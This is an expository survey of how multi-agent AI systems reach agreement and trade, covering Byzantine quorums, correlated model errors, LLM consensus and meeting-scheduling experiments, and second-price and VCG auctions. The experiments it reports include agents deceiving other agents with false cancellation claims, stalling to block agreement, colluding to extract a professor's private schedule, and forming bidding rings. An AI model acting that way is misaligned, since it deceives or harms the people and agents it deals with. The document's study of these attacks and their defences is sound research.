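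Suppose a dishonest leader tries to put two different payments in the same place. Each payment needs confirmation from seven of the ten agents. Two groups of seven have 14 members in total, but there are only ten agents, so at least four agents must belong to both groups. At most three of those are faulty, so at least one is honest. An honest agent confirms only one payment per place, so the two payments can't both go through. In general, two groups of 2*f* + 1 agents out of 3*f* + 1 share at least 2(2*f* + 1) − (3*f* + 1) = *f* + 1 members. Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, summed up the principle as "we can trust the group but not the individuals".

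A simple majority of six would be too small, because two liars could confirm one payment with four honest agents and the other payment with the remaining four. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) gives the general rule. Groups of size *q* must satisfy 2*q* − *n* > *f*, so that any two share an honest member. Also, *q* can be at most *n* − *f*, because otherwise the faulty agents could block everything by staying silent. For ten agents with three faulty, only *q* = 7 meets both conditions.

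Agreement can fail once four of the ten agents are liars. The four could confirm both payments, joining three honest agents on one and the remaining three on the other, so each payment would get seven confirmations.

The protocol keeps the order consistent however slow the network is, but makes progress only if delays don't keep growing indefinitely. A file system that Castro and Liskov built on the protocol ran only 3% slower than the standard unreplicated version.

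### Ten copies of one model

Castro and Liskov assumed that computers fail independently. To make this realistic under attack, they advised giving each one different software, a different administrator and a different password. The quorum argument doesn't need independence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of infrastructure for AI agents, points out that faulty participants may coordinate freely, provided there are no more than *f* of them. Independence still matters for estimating how likely it is that no more than *f* will be faulty.

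Suppose ten agents vote on whether a payment is genuine, approval takes seven votes, and each agent is wrong about 5% of payments. If their errors are independent, four or more agents are wrong on the same payment in about 0.1% of cases. If they all run the same model and fail on the same inputs, this happens in 5% of cases, so the ten agents are no more reliable than one.

For the mixed cases below, we assume that agents running the same model fail together and that different models fail independently.

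| Models behind the ten agents | More than three wrong | Seven or more wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different models | 0.1% | under 0.0001% |
| Four models (3, 3, 2 and 2 agents) | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| Two models (5 agents each) | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| One model | 5% | 5% |

A group split evenly between two models exceeds its fault threshold more often than a group running one model, because the failure of either model makes five of the ten agents faulty. But five votes are not enough to approve a bad payment, so the group usually deadlocks. If all ten agents ran the same model, they would all approve the payment when it failed. For the guarantee to survive the failure of any single model, no model can run more than three of the ten agents.

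Even this table is too optimistic, because different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. If 1% of inputs mislead every model, no mixture of models can get the risk below 1%.

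Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may not be more independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes choosing voters partly by how correlated their failures are, and requiring a mix of models. This is sensible, but it requires measuring the correlations. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) warns that different names, providers or prompts don't prove that voters fail independently, and notes that studies of ordinary software found the same about programs written by separate teams.

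### Language models in consensus protocols

The classical protocols also assume that an honest participant follows its instructions exactly. A language model told to cooperate may not do so.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. No agent had a stake in which number was chosen. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without malicious agents ended in valid agreement. The larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might exist lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Most failures were timeouts, and groups seldom settled on an invalid result, even after the researchers added malicious agents.

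This doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows that a suitable procedure exists when *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, because these agents were improvising their own procedure. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested having ordinary code do part of the work. They gave a similar number task to 15 honest agents running a small Llama model. With two malicious agents present, the honest agents agreed in zero to eight of ten runs, depending on how much randomness the model's settings allowed.

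Anand and Pappas then added a filter from the classical literature. If there may be *f* malicious agents, it removes the *f* highest and *f* lowest proposals before passing the rest to each honest agent's model. With two malicious agents, every run now ended in agreement. The filter also worked when it was set to allow for six malicious agents and there were fewer, which is useful because an operator will rarely know the exact number. However, the malicious agents had no information about the filter and pushed towards extreme values, which it removes. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer adversary could keep its proposals within the honest agents' range.

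Written answers have no highest or lowest value to remove, so in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), evaluator agents score every proposed answer. The system combines the scores with a form of median that resists manipulation as long as most evaluators are honest. Whether most are honest again depends on how the evaluators' errors are related.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that language-model agents kept working with six of seven nodes faulty, far beyond the classical limit. But the "faulty" agents were mostly weaker models answering maths and safety questions that a stronger model handled well. Each task also had only ten questions. A weak model that gets a sum wrong may recognise a correct solution when it sees one, whereas a malicious agent would keep defending the wrong answer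 and claim to be certain of it. The experiment shows that a good answer can spread through a group, but it doesn't change the worst-case bound.

Even a correct protocol can certify something other than what its users want. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) describes such a fault in its own design, which guarded against two malicious agents and required five supporters for a verdict. Eight honest agents judged whether the evidence supported a claim, and split five to three for "insufficient". Two malicious agents then voted "support", which tied the vote. The published tie-break rule favoured "support", so the protocol issued a valid certificate for the honest minority's view. The paper's theorems were true but did not rule out this result. Xu and colleagues fixed the fault with four lines of code that require a clear lead.

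### Scheduling a meeting

Agents working for different people often have to reach agreement. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, studied agents arranging half-hour meetings, where each agent can see its own principal's calendar. In one scenario, between one and seven students each want a separate meeting with a professor. In the other, the professor wants a single meeting with one to seven teaching assistants. Either all the agents ran GPT-5.4, or one of them, usually the professor's, ran Claude Opus 4.8. Each configuration had ten runs, so a difference of ten percentage points is a single run. A run succeeded if everyone agreed on the times and kept their existing commitments.

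Honest agents often failed. With five students seeking separate meetings, both model configurations succeeded in 60% of runs. The professor's agent usually assigned slots in order of arrival and turned later students away instead of moving earlier bookings. With one student and GPT-5.4 on both sides, every run succeeded, but the agents exchanged 162 messages on average. They kept exchanging thanks and acknowledgements after making the booking.

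For group meetings, the way the agents communicated made a large difference. These are the results with five teaching assistants:

| How the agents communicated | Success, GPT-5.4 only | Success, with Claude | Messages, GPT-5.4 only | Messages, with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, separate context for each conversation | 30% | 0% | 242 | 126 |
| One-to-one, context shared across conversations | 50% | 90% | 237 | 204 |
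| Group messages in one order | 60% | 80% | 10 | 46 |

With separate contexts, the professor's agent answered each assistant without seeing what the others had told it. Claude tended to begin by asking everyone for their availability and then couldn't combine the replies. Sharing the context solved that problem but also led the professor's agent to send students updates about meetings that didn't involve them.

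Group messaging cut the number of messages by more than 95% with GPT-5.4 and by about three-quarters with Claude. It didn't reliably improve the success rate, which fell slightly with Claude. The system delivered messages to everyone in the same order but didn't control when agents started writing. In an example from the paper, Alice proposes Tuesday and Cara asks for Wednesday. Bob gives way to Cara, and Alice announces Wednesday just as Cara's message switching back to Tuesday arrives.

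Chugh and colleagues then replaced one teaching assistant's agent with one that answered promptly but kept making excuses. With group messages and five assistants, success fell from 60% to 10% for GPT-5.4 alone and from 80% to 50% with Claude. With shared context and one-to-one messages, it fell from 90% to 40% with Claude but stayed at 50% for GPT-5.4 alone. The stalling agent could disrupt the scheduling without breaking any rule, because nobody had specified how many people were enough for a meeting or who could postpone it. Some agents therefore cancelled a booking that suited everyone else, and others waited for the professor to decide.

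In another test, one agent falsely told another that an existing commitment had been cancelled. The recipient acted on the false claim in every run when all agents used GPT-5.4, and in 20% to 30% of runs when one agent used Claude. The researchers had refined the deceptive requests on GPT-5.4, so the difference may come more from the requests than from the models.

The guarantee of ordered delivery held. A messaging system can number messages and check that everyone receives them in sequence, but it can't check whether a seminar has been cancelled. If the agents had run Castro and Liskov's protocol perfectly, they would all have stored the same false statement in the same place. Lamport and colleagues noted in 1982 that agreement makes every processor use the same reading from a faulty sensor, but the reading may still be meaningless. They recommended using several sensors, such as several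 radars in a missile defence system, and the equivalent for a cancelled seminar is to ask whoever runs it.

Agreement on a time is also not enough if the time is bad for most of the people involved. This problem did not arise in the number experiments because the agents had no preferences.

### The social harness

Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness", software around each agent that manages its dealings with other people's agents. It has five layers, and the guarantees are weaker in the layers that deal with meaning and motives.

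The bottom layer signs every message, so recipients can verify which agent sent it and for which principal. This rules out impersonation whatever other agents do, provided the keys stay secret and somebody has correctly linked them to principals. (Stopping false identities depends on that last step.)

Above it, a communication layer offers group operations, such as collecting one reply from everyone or sending everyone the same result. It could guarantee that all honest agents receive the same messages in the same order. A trusted server could provide this no matter how many agents misbehave. Without such a server, the agents could run a Byzantine protocol themselves, but the guarantee would hold only if the number of misbehaving agents stayed below a threshold. To stop agents from writing replies at the same time, Chugh and colleagues suggest that an agent should start writing only after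 the group has agreed whose turn it is. Sorting the messages afterwards may be too late, since an agent can book or cancel something while composing its reply. Taking turns slows the conversation down, and the rules also have to ensure that malicious agents can't keep an honest one waiting forever.

The third layer is a personal firewall. Ordinary code can reject every message with the wrong format, and that check is exact. The firewall would also use a separate, isolated model to judge whether the content is appropriate and whether the sender has the authority to make a claim. Checking authority can help even when the truth is unknown. For example, a student's agent may have no authority to cancel a faculty meeting, whether or not the meeting is still on. But the model can be wrong, so its check reduces the risk without giving a guarantee.

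The fourth layer contains shared norms, including formal contracts for particular tasks. A contract for seven teaching assistants could require the professor's agent to book the earliest slot that at least six have accepted by Thursday noon. If six assistants accept the same slot, the seventh can't prevent a booking by stalling. Designers can prove this threshold guarantee before anyone uses the contract. However, the seventh assistant may be honest and unable to attend the booked slot. One liar can also still change which slot is booked by accepting one that only five others want.

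Institutions form the top layer. Each agent keeps a signed, tamper-evident record of its conversations. Investigators can use these records to establish who said what and to restrict an offender's access. Investigators may also find patterns no single recipient could see. In one experiment, several agents each asked for a small part of the professor's schedule and pooled the answers. Each request looked ordinary, and the professor's agent disclosed details in every run. Penalties deter such behaviour only if they are large enough and detection is likely enough, as in the sanction calculations for *Institutional AI*. Chugh and colleagues leave open who should set the policies and how much the whole design would slow agents down.

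The harness would still let a teaching assistant who dislikes mornings claim to be busy every morning. The agent's message would be signed, delivered in order and valid under the contract, and nobody could disprove the claim without looking at the assistant's private calendar.

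## Second-price auctions and truthful bidding

A designer can choose rules under which the teaching assistant would gain nothing by lying about mornings. The second-price sealed-bid auction, where the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid, gives this kind of incentive guarantee. William Vickrey analysed the auction in 1961, so economists have had decades to find its weak points, and researchers now also test it on language models.

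### Why bidding one's value is optimal

Suppose three agents bid for an hour of computing time, which is worth $30 to the first agent's principal, $20 to the second's and $10 to the third's. If they all bid these values, the first agent wins, pays $20 and gains $10.

Now take the second agent, and let *m* be the highest bid from the other two, which it doesn't know.

- If *m* is below $20, a bid of $20 wins and gains 20 − *m*. Any other winning bid leads to the same price, and a losing bid gives up the gain.
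- If *m* is above $20, a bid of $20 loses and costs nothing. Any other losing bid has the same result, and a winning bid means paying more than the hour is worth.
- If *m* is exactly $20, the agent gains nothing whether it wins or loses.

For a bidder who values the item at $20, bidding $20 is never worse than any other bid, and every other bid is sometimes worse. If the highest competing bid, *m*, is $17, a bid of $15 loses the auction and misses a $3 gain. If *m* is $22, a bid of $25 wins, but the bidder pays $2 more than the item is worth to them. The same argument works for any value, whether *m* comes from a careful bidder or a broken program.

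The argument works because an agent's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, the first agent would gain nothing by bidding $30 and would have to guess how much lower it could bid and still win.

The auction also guarantees unconditionally that no winner pays more than it bid. A principal who caps its agent's bids at $30 therefore can't lose more than $30, however badly the agent behaves.

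### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment rule

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this idea to decisions beyond who gets a single item. Each participant reports how much it values each possible outcome, and the mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value. Each participant then pays an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the others.

For one participant, let *W*(*a*) be the total value that everyone else reports for outcome *a*, and let *a\** be the outcome chosen. The participant pays

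*p* = max *W*(*a*) − *W*(*a\**),

where the maximum is over all possible outcomes. In the computing auction, the other two agents could have had a value of $20 without the first agent and get nothing with it, so the first agent pays $20.

If the participant's real value for an outcome *a* is *v*(*a*), it ends up with *v*(*a\**) + *W*(*a\**) − max *W*(*a*). Its report can't change the last term. The participant therefore does best when the mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest *v*(*a*) + *W*(*a*), which the mechanism does if the participant reports *v* truthfully.

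Suppose three teaching assistants use this rule to choose between a morning and an afternoon meeting. The first values the afternoon at $6 more than the morning. The second and third prefer the morning, by $5 and $2. If all three report honestly, the morning wins by $7 to $6 and the first assistant pays nothing. If the first assistant reports $8 instead, the afternoon wins, but the assistant pays $7 for something worth $6.

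The rule requires money, or something that works like it, and a lot of information. With 20 different items for sale, there are more than a million possible bundles, and a bidder may value each one differently.

### The ascending clock

People often fail to bid their value in a sealed second-price auction. They do better when a clock shows a rising price and each bidder decides whether to stay in or leave. With the values above, the third agent leaves at $10 and the second at $20, so the first wins and pays $20, just as with sealed bids.

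*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) formalizes the difference. A mechanism with an incentive guarantee for honesty is called *strategy-proof*. It is *obviously* strategy-proof if, at any point where a participant could first depart from the honest strategy, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of staying honest.

Suppose the item is worth $10 to a bidder and the clock shows $8. Leaving now yields zero, while staying until $10 yields at least zero, so leaving can't be better. If the clock shows $11, leaving yields zero and staying yields at most zero, so staying can't be better. The bidder can therefore decide when to leave without considering the other bidders.

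With sealed bids, the same bidder might compare $10 with $11. The best result of bidding $11 is to win at, say, $4 and gain $6. The worst result of bidding $10 is to lose and gain nothing, so $11 looks better. To see that it isn't, the bidder has to notice that whenever $11 wins at $4, $10 would have won at $4 too. Li proved that the obviously best strategies are exactly those that someone could recognise as best without such case-by-case reasoning.

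In Li's laboratory experiment, people played the best strategy significantly more often in the obviously strategy-proof version of each of three mechanisms, even after five rounds with feedback. Obvious strategy-proofness may not fully explain the difference, though. A later study by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that seeing a clock and learning when others dropped out each helped, but bidding step by step had no significant effect of its own.

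### What the proof assumes

The three-case proof is correct, but it relies on several assumptions about the bidders and the auctioneer:

- Each bidder acts alone.
- Each bidder uses one name.
- The auctioneer applies the announced rule.
- Each bidder knows what the item is worth to it and cares only about the current auction.
- Each bidder actually submits the best bid.

### Bidding rings

Suppose the agents with values of $30 and $20 agree that the $20 agent will stay out. The $30 agent then wins and pays $10 instead of $20, and it can give its partner $4 of the savings. Both are better off, and the seller loses $10. If the third agent joined too, the price would fall to zero, or to the seller's minimum price if there is one.

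Incentive guarantees don't cover collusion, and a second-price auction also gives the members of this ring little reason to cheat each other. The first agent still bids $30, so its partner could win only by paying $30 for something worth $20 to it. In a first-price auction, the first agent would bid just over $10, and its partner could cheat and win by bidding $12.

Li excluded such deals by assuming that after the auction "agent 1 cannot send money to agent 2", but software agents with payment accounts often can send each other money. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) analyses repeated second-price auctions among *regret-minimising* agents, which learn to do about as well over time as the best fixed bid would have done. If the agents' owners can pay each other, they have an incentive to do so, and the seller's revenue can fall to zero.

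A minimum price of $15 would limit the seller's loss to $5 in the example. It would also prevent a sale whenever nobody values the item at $15 or more.

### False names in VCG auctions

In a single-item auction, a bidder who submits a second bid under another name can only raise the price they pay, but when several items are for sale, using false names can be very profitable.

Suppose A wants two items only as a pair, worth $10 to it, and B values each item at $6. The items should go to B, since $12 is more than $10. These are B's options under the VCG rule:

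| B's bids | Result | B pays in total | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 per item, one name | B gets both | $10 | $2 |
| $6 per item, two names | B gets both | $8 | $4 |
| $10 per item, two names | B gets both | $0 | $12 |

In the last row, each false name pays for the loss it appears to cause the others. Without the first name, the best total for everyone else would be $10, either from A or from the second name. With the first name present, the second name still gets an item it claims to value at $10, so the first name appears to cause no loss. The same is true of the second name, so neither pays anything.

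The trick can also send the items to the wrong bidder. If B valued each item at only $1, it could still win both for free, even though A values them at $10.

Splitting the bid is risky, however. If A valued the pair at $18, B's two names would still win, but each would pay $8, so B would spend $16 on items worth $12. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) gives examples in which splitting a bid helps the bidder and others in which it hurts.

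*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that a bidder never profits from using false names if the other bidders' combined valuation has diminishing returns, meaning that an extra item never adds more to a large bundle than to a smaller one. A breaks this condition because its first item adds nothing and its second adds $10. Agents assembling a service will often value items this way, since a flight may be useless without a hotel room.

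Designers can build auctions that bidders can't exploit with false names, but these auctions can guarantee only a limited share of the best possible total value. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, this share is at most 2/(*m* + 1) for an auction with *m* items, or one-fifth for nine items. The alternative is to verify who is behind each bid, but such identity binding reduces privacy.

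### A dishonest auctioneer

The winner of a sealed second-price auction usually has to take the auctioneer's word for the second-highest bid. In the computing auction, the auctioneer could see the $30 bid, invent one of $29 and keep the extra $9 without the winner being able to tell. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) quotes a Connecticut auctioneer's admission about a sale in which a trusting elderly customer had mailed in high bids.

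The economists Akbarpour and Li call an auction *credible* if the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules in ways that no bidder could detect. A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays its own bid. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) explains their result that, among auctions that maximise the seller's expected revenue, only the ascending auction is both credible and strategy-proof. The auctioneer in an ascending auction can still invent a rival to raise the price, but doesn't know when the last real bidder will leave, and loses the sale if that bidder leaves before the invented one. With the right minimum price, that risk outweighs the expected gain.

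A seller might also make a secret deal with one bidder. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) finds that the revenue-maximising ascending auction resists such deals when they are made before bidding starts, whereas a first-price auction may not. The analysis doesn't cover repeated auctions, where the parties could build a longer relationship.

Protecting bidders from the auctioneer means that the losers give up some privacy. An ascending clock reveals that the third agent's limit was $10, which the seller could use in a later negotiation. A descending clock could stop once two bidders had accepted, at $30 and $20, and never reveal the third agent's value. But the auctioneer would then know that the winner was willing to pay $30 and could again invent a bid of $29. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) proves that this conflict is general for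 second-price auctions. If the seller can't see how far the losing values lie below the price, the seller can manipulate what the winner pays.

Another option is to let bidders communicate directly. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* studies auctions in which any buyer can send a message to everyone, so that the auctioneer doesn't control all the information. A group channel like the one in the social harness could carry these messages. Bidders would also need to commit to their bids before anyone reveals one, or the auctioneer could still add a false bid after seeing the real ones.

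### Bidders that learn

A learning agent may never discover that it should bid its value. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, studied users who each tell a learning agent what an item is worth and let it bid in a long series of second-price auctions. They gave one agent a value of 1 and the other a value of 0.5. The first agent paid about 0.27 on average, but it would have paid 0.5 each time if both had bid truthfully.

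This happens because the first agent soon learns to bid above 0.5. The second agent then loses with any bid between 0 and 0.5 and earns nothing. Bidding 0.5 is still one of its best strategies, but the lower bids are now equally good, so its bids stay spread out and the first agent pays whatever they happen to be.

This gives users a reason to lie to their own agents. Suppose a user values the item at 0.4 and faces an agent with a value of 0.5. If the user is honest, their agent always loses in the long run. If they tell it that the item is worth 1, it always wins, at an average price of about 0.27, and the user gains about 0.13 per auction. Kolumbus and Nisan's companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), finds that users of learning agents generally have such incentives, in other games as well as auctions. (They don't in first-price auctions with a common class of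 learners, a contrast that matters again for pricing agents.)

A platform might therefore run a strategy-proof auction and still receive false values, because users submit their values to learning agents rather than to the auction.

### Bidders that don't know their value

The proof also assumes that each bidder knows what the item is worth to it. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) built markets in which an agent buys a partly finished task, works on it and sells it to the next agent. The task's value to an agent depends on what the next agent will pay. Even in theory, truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in this setting only for agents that care about nothing beyond the current transaction.

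Language models also estimate their own costs and chances of success poorly, so Gemp and colleagues trained a small separate network to estimate each agent's value. If a finished task pays $10, an attempt costs $1 and an agent succeeds 60% of the time, the task is worth $5 to that agent. If the agent estimates its success rate at 90%, it will truthfully bid $8, and if it wins and pays $7, it will lose $2 on average. Auctions tend to select agents that overrate themselves, because those agents bid the most.

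### Language models in second-price auctions

Even an agent that knows its value has to work out the right bid or follow good advice. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested this with three bidders per auction and values drawn at random from $0 to $49. It compared sealed bids with a clock auction in which the price rose in 50-cent steps and bidders couldn't see when others left. The study deliberately used four older models that still made mistakes. The table gives the average difference between bid and value.

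| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four bid too low on average and did better with the clock. The averages make some look more accurate than they were, since high and low bids partly cancel out. Claude's sealed bids were typically about $2 away from its value.

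The models' most common written plan was to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction and may explain what went wrong. GPT-4o bid 82% to 88% of its value on average whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

Adding a short explanation that the bid determines whether you win, but not what you pay, cut the average size of the error from $3.20 to $1.95. Setting out the possible outcomes cut it to $1.29. Asking the models to think about what their opponents would do increased the error from $3.16 to $3.93. Each improvement was statistically significant on its own, but narrowly missed the usual threshold after correcting for all twenty prompts in the study. None of the 600 plans written after the short explanation repeated its point, so a designer who read only the plans would have missed the improvement.

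An appendix covers four more capable models, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their average error with the standard instructions was only $0.03, which left almost no room for the explanations to help. Zhu and colleagues then described the same rule differently, telling each bidder that the other bids set a "price to win". Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many of its plans, it had correctly worked out the best bid for a first-price auction instead, which is two-thirds of one's value when there are three bidders. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. More capable models can mostly find the best bid, but the platform still has to test its wording on the models that will read it.

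Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compared models with people. They reconstructed human bidding from the summary statistics of published experiments, so the human figures are approximate. These are the average errors as a percentage of the average bid that theory recommends:

| Bidders | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
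| Humans | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |

The three large models without extended reasoning did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do. They also did better with clock auctions where there was enough data to tell, so the usual advice to use a clock auction for human bidders seems to carry over to these models. GPT-5-mini made too few errors for a meaningful ranking, and the order was reversed for the small Llama model.

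In second-price auctions, people mostly bid too much, while GPT-4o and Gemini mostly bid too little. Low bids can reduce the seller's revenue. If all three agents in the computing auction bid 12% below their values, the first still wins but pays $17.60 instead of $20.

An auction can thus give the item to the bidder who values it most even if no one bids truthfully. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 auctions with each of two models, and the bidder who valued the item most won every time. One model always bid its exact value, while the other usually came close but bid its exact value only 3.3% of the time.

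### Matching without money

Some strategy-proof mechanisms don't use payments. In *deferred acceptance*, students rank schools and apply to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until there are no more rejections. A student loses nothing by listing a popular school first, because a rejection doesn't reduce their chances elsewhere. Ranking schools honestly is therefore a student's best strategy, whatever the others do.

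In Zhu and colleagues' tests with four students and four schools, the four older models put 1% to 8% of school pairs in the wrong order, even though the prompt included the student's true ranking. The prompt also identified the popular schools, but popularity shouldn't affect an honest ranking. Explaining that rejections only redirect an application cut the average error from 4.2% to 0.2%. Asking the models to think one step ahead raised it to 7.8%.

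The researchers also tried an obviously strategy-proof version that asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether a school is the student's favourite among those left. This version exists only for certain school priorities. Gemini and GPT-4o made no mistakes, Gemma made three in 210 decisions, and Claude made 16 in 194. These rates measure wrong answers rather than misordered pairs, so they don't show whether the questions worked better than full rankings.

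*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents' results came closer to the designer's intention under strategy-proof rules. But when it compared a strategy-proof mechanism with one that wasn't, the difference in how often agents told the truth varied by model.

### Do prompts break the guarantee?

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, presents a theorem that appears to show that the VCG guarantee fails altogether for language models. The theorem concerns agents whose preferences depend on their prompts, so the same model might prefer outcome *a* under one prompt and *a′* under another. It states that for any VCG payment scheme with at least two such agents, there is some assignment of prompts under which truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy.

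In the proof, an agent whose prompt makes it prefer *a* reports the values it would have had under the other prompt. The mechanism then chooses *a′*. Guo argues that the agent can gain from this because its payment falls by more than it loses from the worse outcome.

The payment formula in this proof has the wrong sign. The standard rule charges an agent the best total value the others could get without it, minus the total they get with it, but Guo reverses the subtraction. Under the reversed formula, the agent in the computing auction that values the hour at $20 could bid $31, win, and receive $30 as well as the hour, gaining $50 by lying. Its preferences never changed, so the failure comes from the formula, not from prompts.

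With the correct sign, the lie can't increase the agent's payoff. Moving from *a* to *a′* changes that payoff by [*v*(*a′*) + *W*(*a′*)] − [*v*(*a*) + *W*(*a*)], where *v* is the agent's value under its actual prompt. The mechanism chose *a* under the truthful report because *a* had the highest total, so this difference is zero or negative. Guo notes that the argument assumes agents know their own values under the prompt they have. The standard proof requires exactly this, regardless of where those values came from.

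So the theorem doesn't refute the guarantee, but prompt-dependence does expose its limits. VCG makes it optimal to report the values the agent is acting on, which may not be the principal's. Suppose the hour is worth $30 to the principal, but an instruction to "spend carefully" leads the agent to treat it as worth $15. It bids $15, loses to the $20 bid, and the principal misses a gain of $10. If the principal writes "we really need this" instead, the agent might act as though the hour were worth $50 and pay $40 for it. In both cases the auction worked properly and the agent reported its value honestly. (Agents can misrepresent their owners' tastes in marketplaces, too.)

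The principal at least has a good reason to instruct the agent correctly. If the agent bids whatever value it receives, giving it the true value is the principal's best strategy in a single auction, by the same three cases as before. This no longer holds for the learning agents that Kolumbus and Nisan studied.

Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms as the remedy. They make the best action easier to find, but an agent that believes the hour is worth $15 will still leave a clock auction at $15. A clock auction also gives the agent's preferences more chances to change partway through. Guo's bound on the probability of such a reversal is proportional to the number of decisions. With the thesis's suggested limit on how far prompts shift values, the bound is 2.5% for ten decisions and 15% for the 60 or so decisions in a clock auction that rises to $30 in 50-cent steps.

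The problem is more serious when the seller writes some of the text that the agent reads. A sales pitch in the auction's description could raise the agent's estimate of the item's value, and the agent would then truthfully bid the inflated amount. The principal can prevent this by fixing the value before the agent sees the seller's text and having ordinary code submit it as the bid, since a second-price auction needs no further strategy. But if the agent needs the seller's description to work out what the item is worth, someone has to check that estimate separately, because the auction provides no check on it.

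## Contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation

A second-price auction makes the intended bid each agent's best choice. In many other dealings, the choice that is best for each agent alone leaves all of them worse off. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents from different firms each start with 1 point and can share their test results with the other. Sharing costs the sender 1 point and is worth 2 points to the recipient. Here are the first agent's payoffs, calling sharing "cooperate" and keeping quiet "defect":

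| First agent | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns an agent 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. Two selfish agents therefore both defect and get 1 point each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of changing the rules around such a game: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. None of them forces an agent to cooperate or adds points from outside. Letting the agents talk first doesn't help, because an agent that has promised to cooperate still gains a point by defecting.

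### Repetition

If the same two agents keep meeting, each can respond to what the other did before. Suppose each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, and both agents play the *grim trigger* strategy, which is to cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. The game lasts five rounds on average, so an agent that keeps cooperating expects 10 points. An agent that defects in the first round gets 3 points, then 1 point in each later round, of which there are four on average, for an expected total of 7.

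If the chance of another round is *δ*, cooperating earns 2/(1 − *δ*) and defecting earns 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so cooperation is stable if *δ* is at least one-half.

The agents must not know which round will be the last. If they know there will be ten, nothing they do in round ten can affect the future, so both defect. Round nine then can't affect round ten, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. In practice, though, people play long games of known length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

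Game theorists knew in the 1950s that repetition could sustain cooperation, before anyone had published a proof, so they call the result the *folk theorem*. It covers much more than fair cooperation. If agents are patient enough, repeated play can sustain almost any average payoffs that leave each agent better off than it could make sure of by itself. With a 90% chance of another round, for example, one agent can defect every third round while the other always cooperates. The first averages about 2.3 points a round and the second 1.3. The second agent puts up with this because retaliating would trigger permanent defection, at 1 point a round. (Repeated play can also keep sellers' prices high.)

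### Reputation

Agents in an open market may never meet the same partner twice, but they can look up what a new partner did to others. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues analyse, everyone starts in good standing and loses it by defecting against a partner in good standing. Two agents in good standing cooperate, and otherwise both defect. The sums are the same as before: with an 80% chance of another round, and everyone else in good standing, an agent expects 10 points from cooperating and 7 from defecting. (As printed, the strategy has an agent in bad standing cooperate with a good partner that is about to defect against it, which is not in its interest. The proof needs it to defect as well.)

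This requires quite a long record. Suppose B cheats A, and C then punishes B by defecting. If D meets C next and sees only that C defected, D can't tell whether C was cheating or punishing a cheat. D also needs to know who C's partner was and what that partner had done.

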